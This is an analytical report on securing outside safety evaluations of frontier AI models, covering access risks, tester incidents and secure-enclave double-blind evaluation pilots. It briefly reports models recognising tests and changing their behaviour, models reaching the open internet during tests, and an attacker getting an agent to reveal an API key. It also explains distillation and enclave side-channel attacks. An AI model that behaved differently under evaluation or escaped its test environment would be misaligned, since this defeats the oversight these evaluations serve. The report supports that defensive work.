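Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models. Developers decide case by case, and their security expectations vary. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* concludes that testers may therefore keep access indefinitely after they no longer need it. The inference is reasonable, but Hurel and colleagues don't identify any tester who did so.

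The danger of a forgotten account depends on what it gives access to. If the model is already on sale, a thief mostly gets free use of it. An account that gives access to a helpful-only version, or automatically receives each new checkpoint, is much more valuable. Closing every account after each test would also have a drawback, because UK AISI found the jump in Mythos Preview's abilities by testing a later checkpoint. Developers could let accounts expire by default and renew them quickly when a new checkpoint is ready.

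Monitoring is harder to settle. The study recommends catching theft by logging and reviewing testers' sessions and watching for unusual activity. But a host that honoured UK AISI's wish for no logging might not notice a stranger using the institute's login. The European Commission's power to have logging switched off creates the same problem. A host could still record how many requests arrive and where they come from, which might expose a thief.

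### Incidents involving testers

METR has had two near-misses. In one, in March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server when a flaw switched off the login check without anyone noticing. An attacker got an agent to reveal an API key, then used the key for three weeks and spent about $600,000 in credits that the model's developer had given METR for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.

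The stolen key gave access only to public models, and METR (2026) believes that the attackers saw nothing sensitive. The theft still shows why testers are hard to monitor. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that METR's staff normally use so many tokens that the extra traffic didn't stand out. METR also had no way to cap spending on the free credits.

In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. A public tool for viewing transcripts had a bug that could have exposed unpublished evaluation data, and METR had accidentally loaded sensitive model data into the same database. The attackers probed the tool but apparently missed the bug, which an independent researcher reported. METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems.

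These incidents match three of the study's categories: stolen credentials, lingering access and accidental exposure. They provide better evidence that attackers target evaluators than the workshops do, but two incidents at one unusually open organisation aren't enough to tell how common such attacks are.

In a more serious case, members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, Bloomberg reported. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). They located the model using details exposed in a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company. Bloomberg's source said the group used Mythos regularly, though not for hacking, and could also reach other unreleased Anthropic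 models.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor it didn't name. It had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor. The word "evaluates" could also mean rating ordinary answers rather than testing for dangerous abilities. This is still the closest public case to a breach through a tester, and an insider seems to have made it possible.

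*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security executive who guessed from the leak that China must already have the model. He also estimated that thousands of people at Anthropic's partner companies probably had access. If so, a spy had many easier targets than a government institute. There appears to be no public case of anyone breaking into a government institute to obtain a developer's secrets.

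### How much testers should see

Testers mostly complain that they see too little. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), an expert said that because companies grant access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side". He blamed this dependence for short testing periods and limited access. According to RUSI, some security researchers in the companies' vetted programmes don't know what kind of access they have.

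RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants at a May 2026 event said testing a model only through its ordinary interface was no longer enough. Models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, so testers may need to see a model's raw reasoning and what happens inside its network. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, asks for white-box access for the same reason. In a June progress report, METR (2026) wrote that deeper access had let it set a limit on a risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. Both organisations benefit from deeper access, but METR's account is stronger support because it describes a completed assessment rather than a prediction.

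Deeper access would move testers into riskier rows of the matrix. If a tester can read a model's weights, a thief could copy and keep them, whereas a stolen login stops working when the host cancels it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the resulting impasse, in which developers refuse such access to protect trade secrets. It proposes a technical solution, and the pilots that use secure enclaves also take a technical approach.

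### Recommendations

Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual measures against most of the risks they identify. Developers would handle the technical measures, such as making logins expire automatically and requiring hardware security keys. Developers and testers would share most of the others, including staff training, checklists for closing accounts and agreements to report breaches. Testers would have to pass a security assessment before getting access. The paper lists no measures specifically for model manipulation, the main danger of letting testers change a model's internals, though it does include a suggestion that testers fine-tune models only in an isolated environment.

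For the longer term, the study recommends common terms for levels of access, shared security practices, and regular revision as developers and testers report incidents. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear energy, which already has recognised international guidelines and national regulators. Some of this work has begun. After models reached the open internet during tests at UK AISI and Irregular, OpenAI (2026) promised to review its approach to outside testing, including how testers handle credentials and report incidents.

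The first recommendation in RUSI's online summary of the study is not to let security concerns get in the way of safety-critical evaluation. The workshops couldn't prove that this is the right balance, since nobody measured the harm from thefts or from tests that never happened. For black-box access, METR's experience supports the recommendation, because spending limits and better-separated systems would have prevented or reduced most of the damage without cancelling any tests. The case for the recommendation is weaker for access to weights, because a theft might be impossible to undo.

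Strict security requirements could also shut out some testers. Participants at the RUSI event wanted more countries outside the West to take part in evaluation, but a new institute with a small budget may struggle to pass a developer's security assessment. If it tested jointly with a better-equipped partner, as Singapore's institute already does, it could contribute questions and language skills without holding the login credentials.

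## Pilots that hide the model and the tests from each other

A thief who broke into a tester's systems could take much less if the tester never held the host's secrets, and the host could learn little from test questions it never saw. OpenMined, an American non-profit that writes privacy software, has tried to hide both the secrets and the questions at once by using secure enclaves, hardware that keeps data encrypted while computing on it. It has helped run two pilots, the second with a commercial Google model.

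An ordinary test through the host's interface already hides the weights from the tester, so an enclave mostly helps the tester, by hiding the questions from the host. The host also gets a score that people are more likely to believe, because the host can't have trained the model on those questions.

### What the hardware promises

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says processor makers developed the technology to protect data while a computer is using it. Cloud customers could already encrypt data on disk and the network, but the cloud company could still read the memory of the machines it rented out. *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the second pilot, explains that an enclave gives its user two protections.

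One is privacy. The chip creates a new key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Someone who removed the memory and read it would find only scrambled data.

The other is evidence that the machine is running the right program. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does. The chip signs the list of hashes with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so anyone can check the signature. The signed list is called an attestation.

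A hash identifies a piece of software but doesn't show what the software does. To find that out, the tester needs reproducible builds, meaning that the software's developers publish the source code and a way to build it that always produces exactly the same file. The tester can then read the code, build it and compare hashes, or pay an auditor to do so. If the software has been swapped, one honest person publishing the mismatch is enough to expose it.

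The software must also be unable to leak anything. An administrator who could log in after the attestation could change the program, so the operating system has to block remote logins. Nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the chip's firmware, so every user has to trust the manufacturer. *Double Blind Evals* considers this tolerable because the firmware is the same for every customer, so a cloud company cannot use it to target one of them.

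### A secret test, step by step

So far, this protects one customer from a cloud company. A double-blind evaluation has two customers who also want to hide things from each other, so both have to check the machine before they use it. The procedure in *Double Blind Evals* goes roughly like this:

1. One side rents a machine with suitable chips and starts the enclave. It can switch the machine off later, but has no other special power over it.
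2. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation. The request contains a random number that the enclave must include in its reply, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The reply also contains an encryption key that only this enclave can use.
3. Each side compares the hashes with those of the software it expects, and sends nothing unless they all match.
4. The two sides can exchange a fake model and fake questions in the right format, so that each can write and try out its code.
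5. The host uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester uploads its questions and scoring code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs only what both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to one side or both, as they agreed in advance.
8. The enclave shuts down, which destroys the memory key and anything it was protecting.

The sixth step is the hardest because the code may contain trade secrets. Each side can therefore black out parts of its code. A model's code mostly combines elementary operations from public libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers, and the secret is in how it combines them. A program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave, so the tester can approve those parts without reading them.

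The approved list doesn't cover the results. If the host received the model's answers, the host's hidden code could copy the test questions into them. A tester that wants to keep its questions secret should therefore be the only one to receive the answers.

### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI first tried a version of this procedure in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal with public materials. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, stood in for UK AISI's confidential tests.

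Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the computation and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Participants also found the process too technical and wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser.

The rehearsal showed that a company and a foreign government body could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement. But the British researcher could see the model's full architecture, which for a closed model would have revealed far more than a tester could work out from its answers. Beers and Toner (2025) point out in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic could also read the institute's evaluation code, though not its dataset.

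### Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

The second pilot protected real secrets. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August 2026 in the post *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The company supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and two testers examined it separately.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, went first. It used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, which keeps some questions in reserve. No model had ever processed the questions AVERI used, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private questions to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

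| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, secret weights |
| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, public | Reserve AILuminate questions, and a private Singaporean set |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google |
| Main processor | AMD | Intel |
| GPU | Nvidia H100 | One Nvidia H100 with 80 GB of memory |
| Who could read the answers | The researcher who started the test | The testers, but not Google |

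AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers from their own run. They then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The partners published the method but no safety scores. AVERI says it took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

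The technical report says the enclave slows computation by less than 5%. That figure comes from a 2023 blog post by Nvidia, which sells the chip, and the team doesn't report measuring the slowdown in the pilot.

Google calls Flash Lite "frontier class", although it was the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family. It had been generally available for about a year, so both testers could have queried it through an ordinary account. The pilot is therefore good evidence that a company will put a commercial model's weights into such a machine, but it doesn't show that a company would do the same with its best unreleased model.

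### What the testers took on trust

*Double Blind Evals* discloses several gaps. Rewriting the model to use only public libraries would have taken too much engineering work, so some of Google's code stayed proprietary and the automatic check couldn't cover all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this.

Outsiders also couldn't fully check the operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce the exact file.

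The third gap is that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break them. In this pilot, the cloud company was also the host, which the testers wanted to hide their questions from. The 2024 rehearsal was better in this respect because neither side owned the cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia did the checking. A tester could close this gap by insisting on a third company's cloud and doing its own verification.

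There is no sign that Google tried to read the questions. The arrangement protects well against accidents, such as an engineer adding stored prompts to a training set, and developers training on benchmark questions is mainly a problem of this kind. It protects less well against a host that deliberately tries to read the questions, and least well when the host's own government has ordered it to help. A foreign government afraid of exposing its intelligence is worried about these deliberate efforts.

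### Known weaknesses of enclaves

Researchers have broken enclaves in several ways. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a prototype of a similar system, lists three types of attack that they have published since 2021:

- Side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs, such as how long an operation takes.
- Active attacks, in which whoever controls the machine interferes with the enclave while it runs.
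- Memory aliasing, in which two memory addresses secretly lead to the same place, so that an attacker can get at data through the wrong one.

Manufacturers fix many of these flaws once researchers report them. An attestation includes the chip's firmware version, so a tester can refuse to use a machine with a known weakness. This doesn't help against flaws that nobody has published, and a later repair can't make a stolen test secret again.

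The machine's operator is usually best placed to carry out such attacks, because it controls the surrounding software and can physically reach the hardware, so it matters more who owns the cloud. Timing leaks could also become more likely with larger models. Trask and colleagues warn that when many GPUs work together, the timing of messages between them might reveal how the developer built the model.

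An enclave also protects only what is inside it. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a protected H100 and a protected main processor as two nested enclaves, and says the whole path from the user's computer has to be secure as well. If a tester's laptop is infected, the test questions can leak even if the chips are secure.

### What each side can still learn

Even if the enclave works perfectly, the host still knows who is testing its model, when, and usually on what subject. Google knew that AVERI's questions came from AILuminate, whose general subjects are public, and it is also public that Singapore asked about harmful content in its own context. The enclave hid the wording of the questions and which answers the testers found alarming, at least until AVERI reported to Google.

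The host may also be able to estimate how many questions the tester asked, especially if the host runs the machine. It would multiply the model's total output speed by the length of the test, then divide by the typical length of an answer. For example, a machine that writes 1,000 tokens per second for 100 minutes produces 6 million tokens, or about 10,000 answers of 600 tokens each.

Decoys would hide this with much less effort than in an ordinary test, where they have to look convincing. The host can't read decoys inside an enclave, so the tester could pad every test to the same length with nonsense. The tester could also ask the host to approve code that accepts any question in an agreed format. Without that, each follow-up test would need a new approval, which would show the host that something had caught the tester's attention.

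The tester learns mostly from the model's answers, which the enclave has to release to someone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would reveal only the final result to either side. A score alone gives away very little, since 1,000 questions allow only 1,001 possible scores, or about 10 bits of information. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI received the full answers instead.

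A limit on how much data leaves the enclave would protect the weights but wouldn't prevent distillation. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, would take up 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. If each test could release only 40 megabytes, a thief would need 18,600 tests to copy the model. But 40 megabytes could also hold 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, at about four characters per token. Anthropic considers 10,000 exchanges roughly enough for a distillation attack.

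A host that can't read the prompts can't spot questions meant for distillation. Both sides could approve a small program that runs inside the enclave, counts the answers and reports whether the questions stay on the agreed subject. This would also give the host the assurance about the tester's conduct that Bucknall and colleagues say it needs. The published accounts of the two pilots don't describe such a check.

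### Larger models and deeper tests

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) noted that Nvidia's protection for the H100 worked on only one GPU at a time, a serious limit because the leading models need many. A year later, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) reported in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, had run GLM-5.1 on eight protected H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma work with Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave software, so they have an interest in the result.

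Pour Demain wanted to show that testers could examine a model's internals without being able to take the model. It used vllm-lens, a tool from UK AISI that copies a model's internal activations as it runs. The enclave made GLM-5.1 only 6.7% slower in ordinary use, but with the tool attached, protected runs took 33% to 38% longer than unprotected ones.

The difference comes from the link between the main processor and the GPU. The GPU computes at nearly full speed, but the system has to encrypt everything that passes over the link. Normally the software records the instructions for writing a token and replays them with a single command. The tool can't read the model's internals during a replay, so the processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions for each token. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could avoid part of the slowdown, and a tester could probably tolerate it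 anyway.

In the Gemini pilot, enclaves mainly protected the tester's questions. A test of a model's internals would also expose the host's secrets, so enclaves would have to protect those too. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives testers useful signals from inside the model without giving them the weights, and limits how much information can leave.

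Some companies also lack the right hardware. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not support this protection in October 2025. The pilot used an Nvidia GPU instead. A host that runs its best model on unprotected chips would first have to move it to protected ones, and the tester would then have to check that it still behaved like the version the host sells.

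Cyber tests are a bigger obstacle. In both pilots the testers sent in questions and collected answers, but in a cyber range like "The Last Ones" the model attacks a simulated network. The tester would have to either put that whole network inside enclaves or connect it to the model from outside. If the connection came from outside, the host would want proof that the weights couldn't get out through it. Neither pilot tried this.

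*Double Blind Evals* speculates that enclaves could also help contain a model during such tests. If the model altered its test environment, the hashes would no longer match and the machine would stop. But the attestation it describes measures software only as it loads, so detecting such changes would require continued measurement during the test.

### Hardware made in one of the rival states

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. Britain and Singapore already depend on American chips and models, so trusting these manufacturers adds little to the risks they have accepted.

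A Chinese institute testing a closed American model would be in a much worse position. The US government could order the host, the cloud company and the chip makers all to cooperate. If it obtained a manufacturer's signing keys, it could forge an attestation for a machine with no protection, and the machine would pass every check by the Chinese side. Using the same firmware for every customer wouldn't prevent this, because the unprotected machine wouldn't need to run that firmware. American export controls also make it harder for Chinese experts to study the H100, the chip they would have to trust.

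*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says secure evaluation is "nearly solved in theory" for basic tests, but that existing hardware may not be secure enough for international verification. American testers would face the same problem in reverse if they had to send their questions to a Chinese-made chip. A host could also object to the chip unless the machine stayed in the host's country and under the host's control.

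The two governments could run the same test on an American-made machine and a Chinese-made one. If the scores agreed, both could be more confident that the result had not been faked on either machine. But the weights and the questions would be harder to keep secret, because they would be on two machines, and either might leak.

A rival's testers could still use an enclave for questions whose exposure they could tolerate. The enclave would make accidental leaks less likely, and the testers would keep anything based on secret intelligence out of it. Chips that both states had helped design or inspect might eventually protect the tests better, but neither government has much reason to let the other's engineers near its chip industry.

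### Other ways to keep the secrets

Bucknall and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Casper and colleagues that combines technical, physical and legal ways of protecting a host's model. Enclaves are a technical remedy, and their main competitors look like this:

| Method | Who could read the questions | Who could copy the weights | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-logging contract | Tester and host | Host | The host's word |
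| A copy of the weights on the tester's machines | Tester | Host and tester | The tester's word and its security |
| Testing at the host's premises | Tester, and usually the host | Host | Rules and supervision |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Tester and host, in current proposals | Host | Mathematics |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Tester, and perhaps the operator | Host, and perhaps the operator | The operator |
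| Secure enclave | Tester | Host | The chip maker, and whoever checks the attestation |

Contracts are the cheapest option, and they work with every kind of test, including cyber ranges. Google's own accounts differ slightly on how well they work. Isaac and colleagues say that zero-logging and contracts have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. *Double Blind Evals*, which has many Google co-authors, warns that such arrangements might not prevent accidental leaks into training data. Both may be right, since such a leak would be very hard to notice.

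Giving the tester the weights would protect the questions completely. As far as the pilot's organisers know, no outside evaluator has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. A host that agreed to this would have to accept the risk of the weights being stolen through the tester.

Hosts accept visits more readily. In the summer of 2026, reviewers for METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Research. The scope, which OpenAI and the reviewers had agreed on beforehand, excluded how the behaviour arose during training. A visit lets the host show sensitive records without sending them anywhere, but visitors usually work on the host's machines, so their questions aren't hidden from the host.

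Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on a chip maker, but the existing proposals still let the host see the test. Homomorphic encryption, another cryptographic method, computes on data without decrypting it. It could in principle hide the questions from the host, but it is still far too slow for large models.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that rival states use a data centre both sides trust, so that neither has to trust the other's chips as much. But it notes that the tester might struggle to confirm that the host had brought the right model. Attestation could help if the two sides could agree on the hardware.

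For an institute like Britain's, which often gets only a few days with a new model, preparation time may matter more than computing speed. *Double Blind Evals* says the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. The two sides could do most of that work once, before any launch, and reuse the approved software for later models. They would need to review it again only when the host changed the code that runs its model, which could happen often with new designs.
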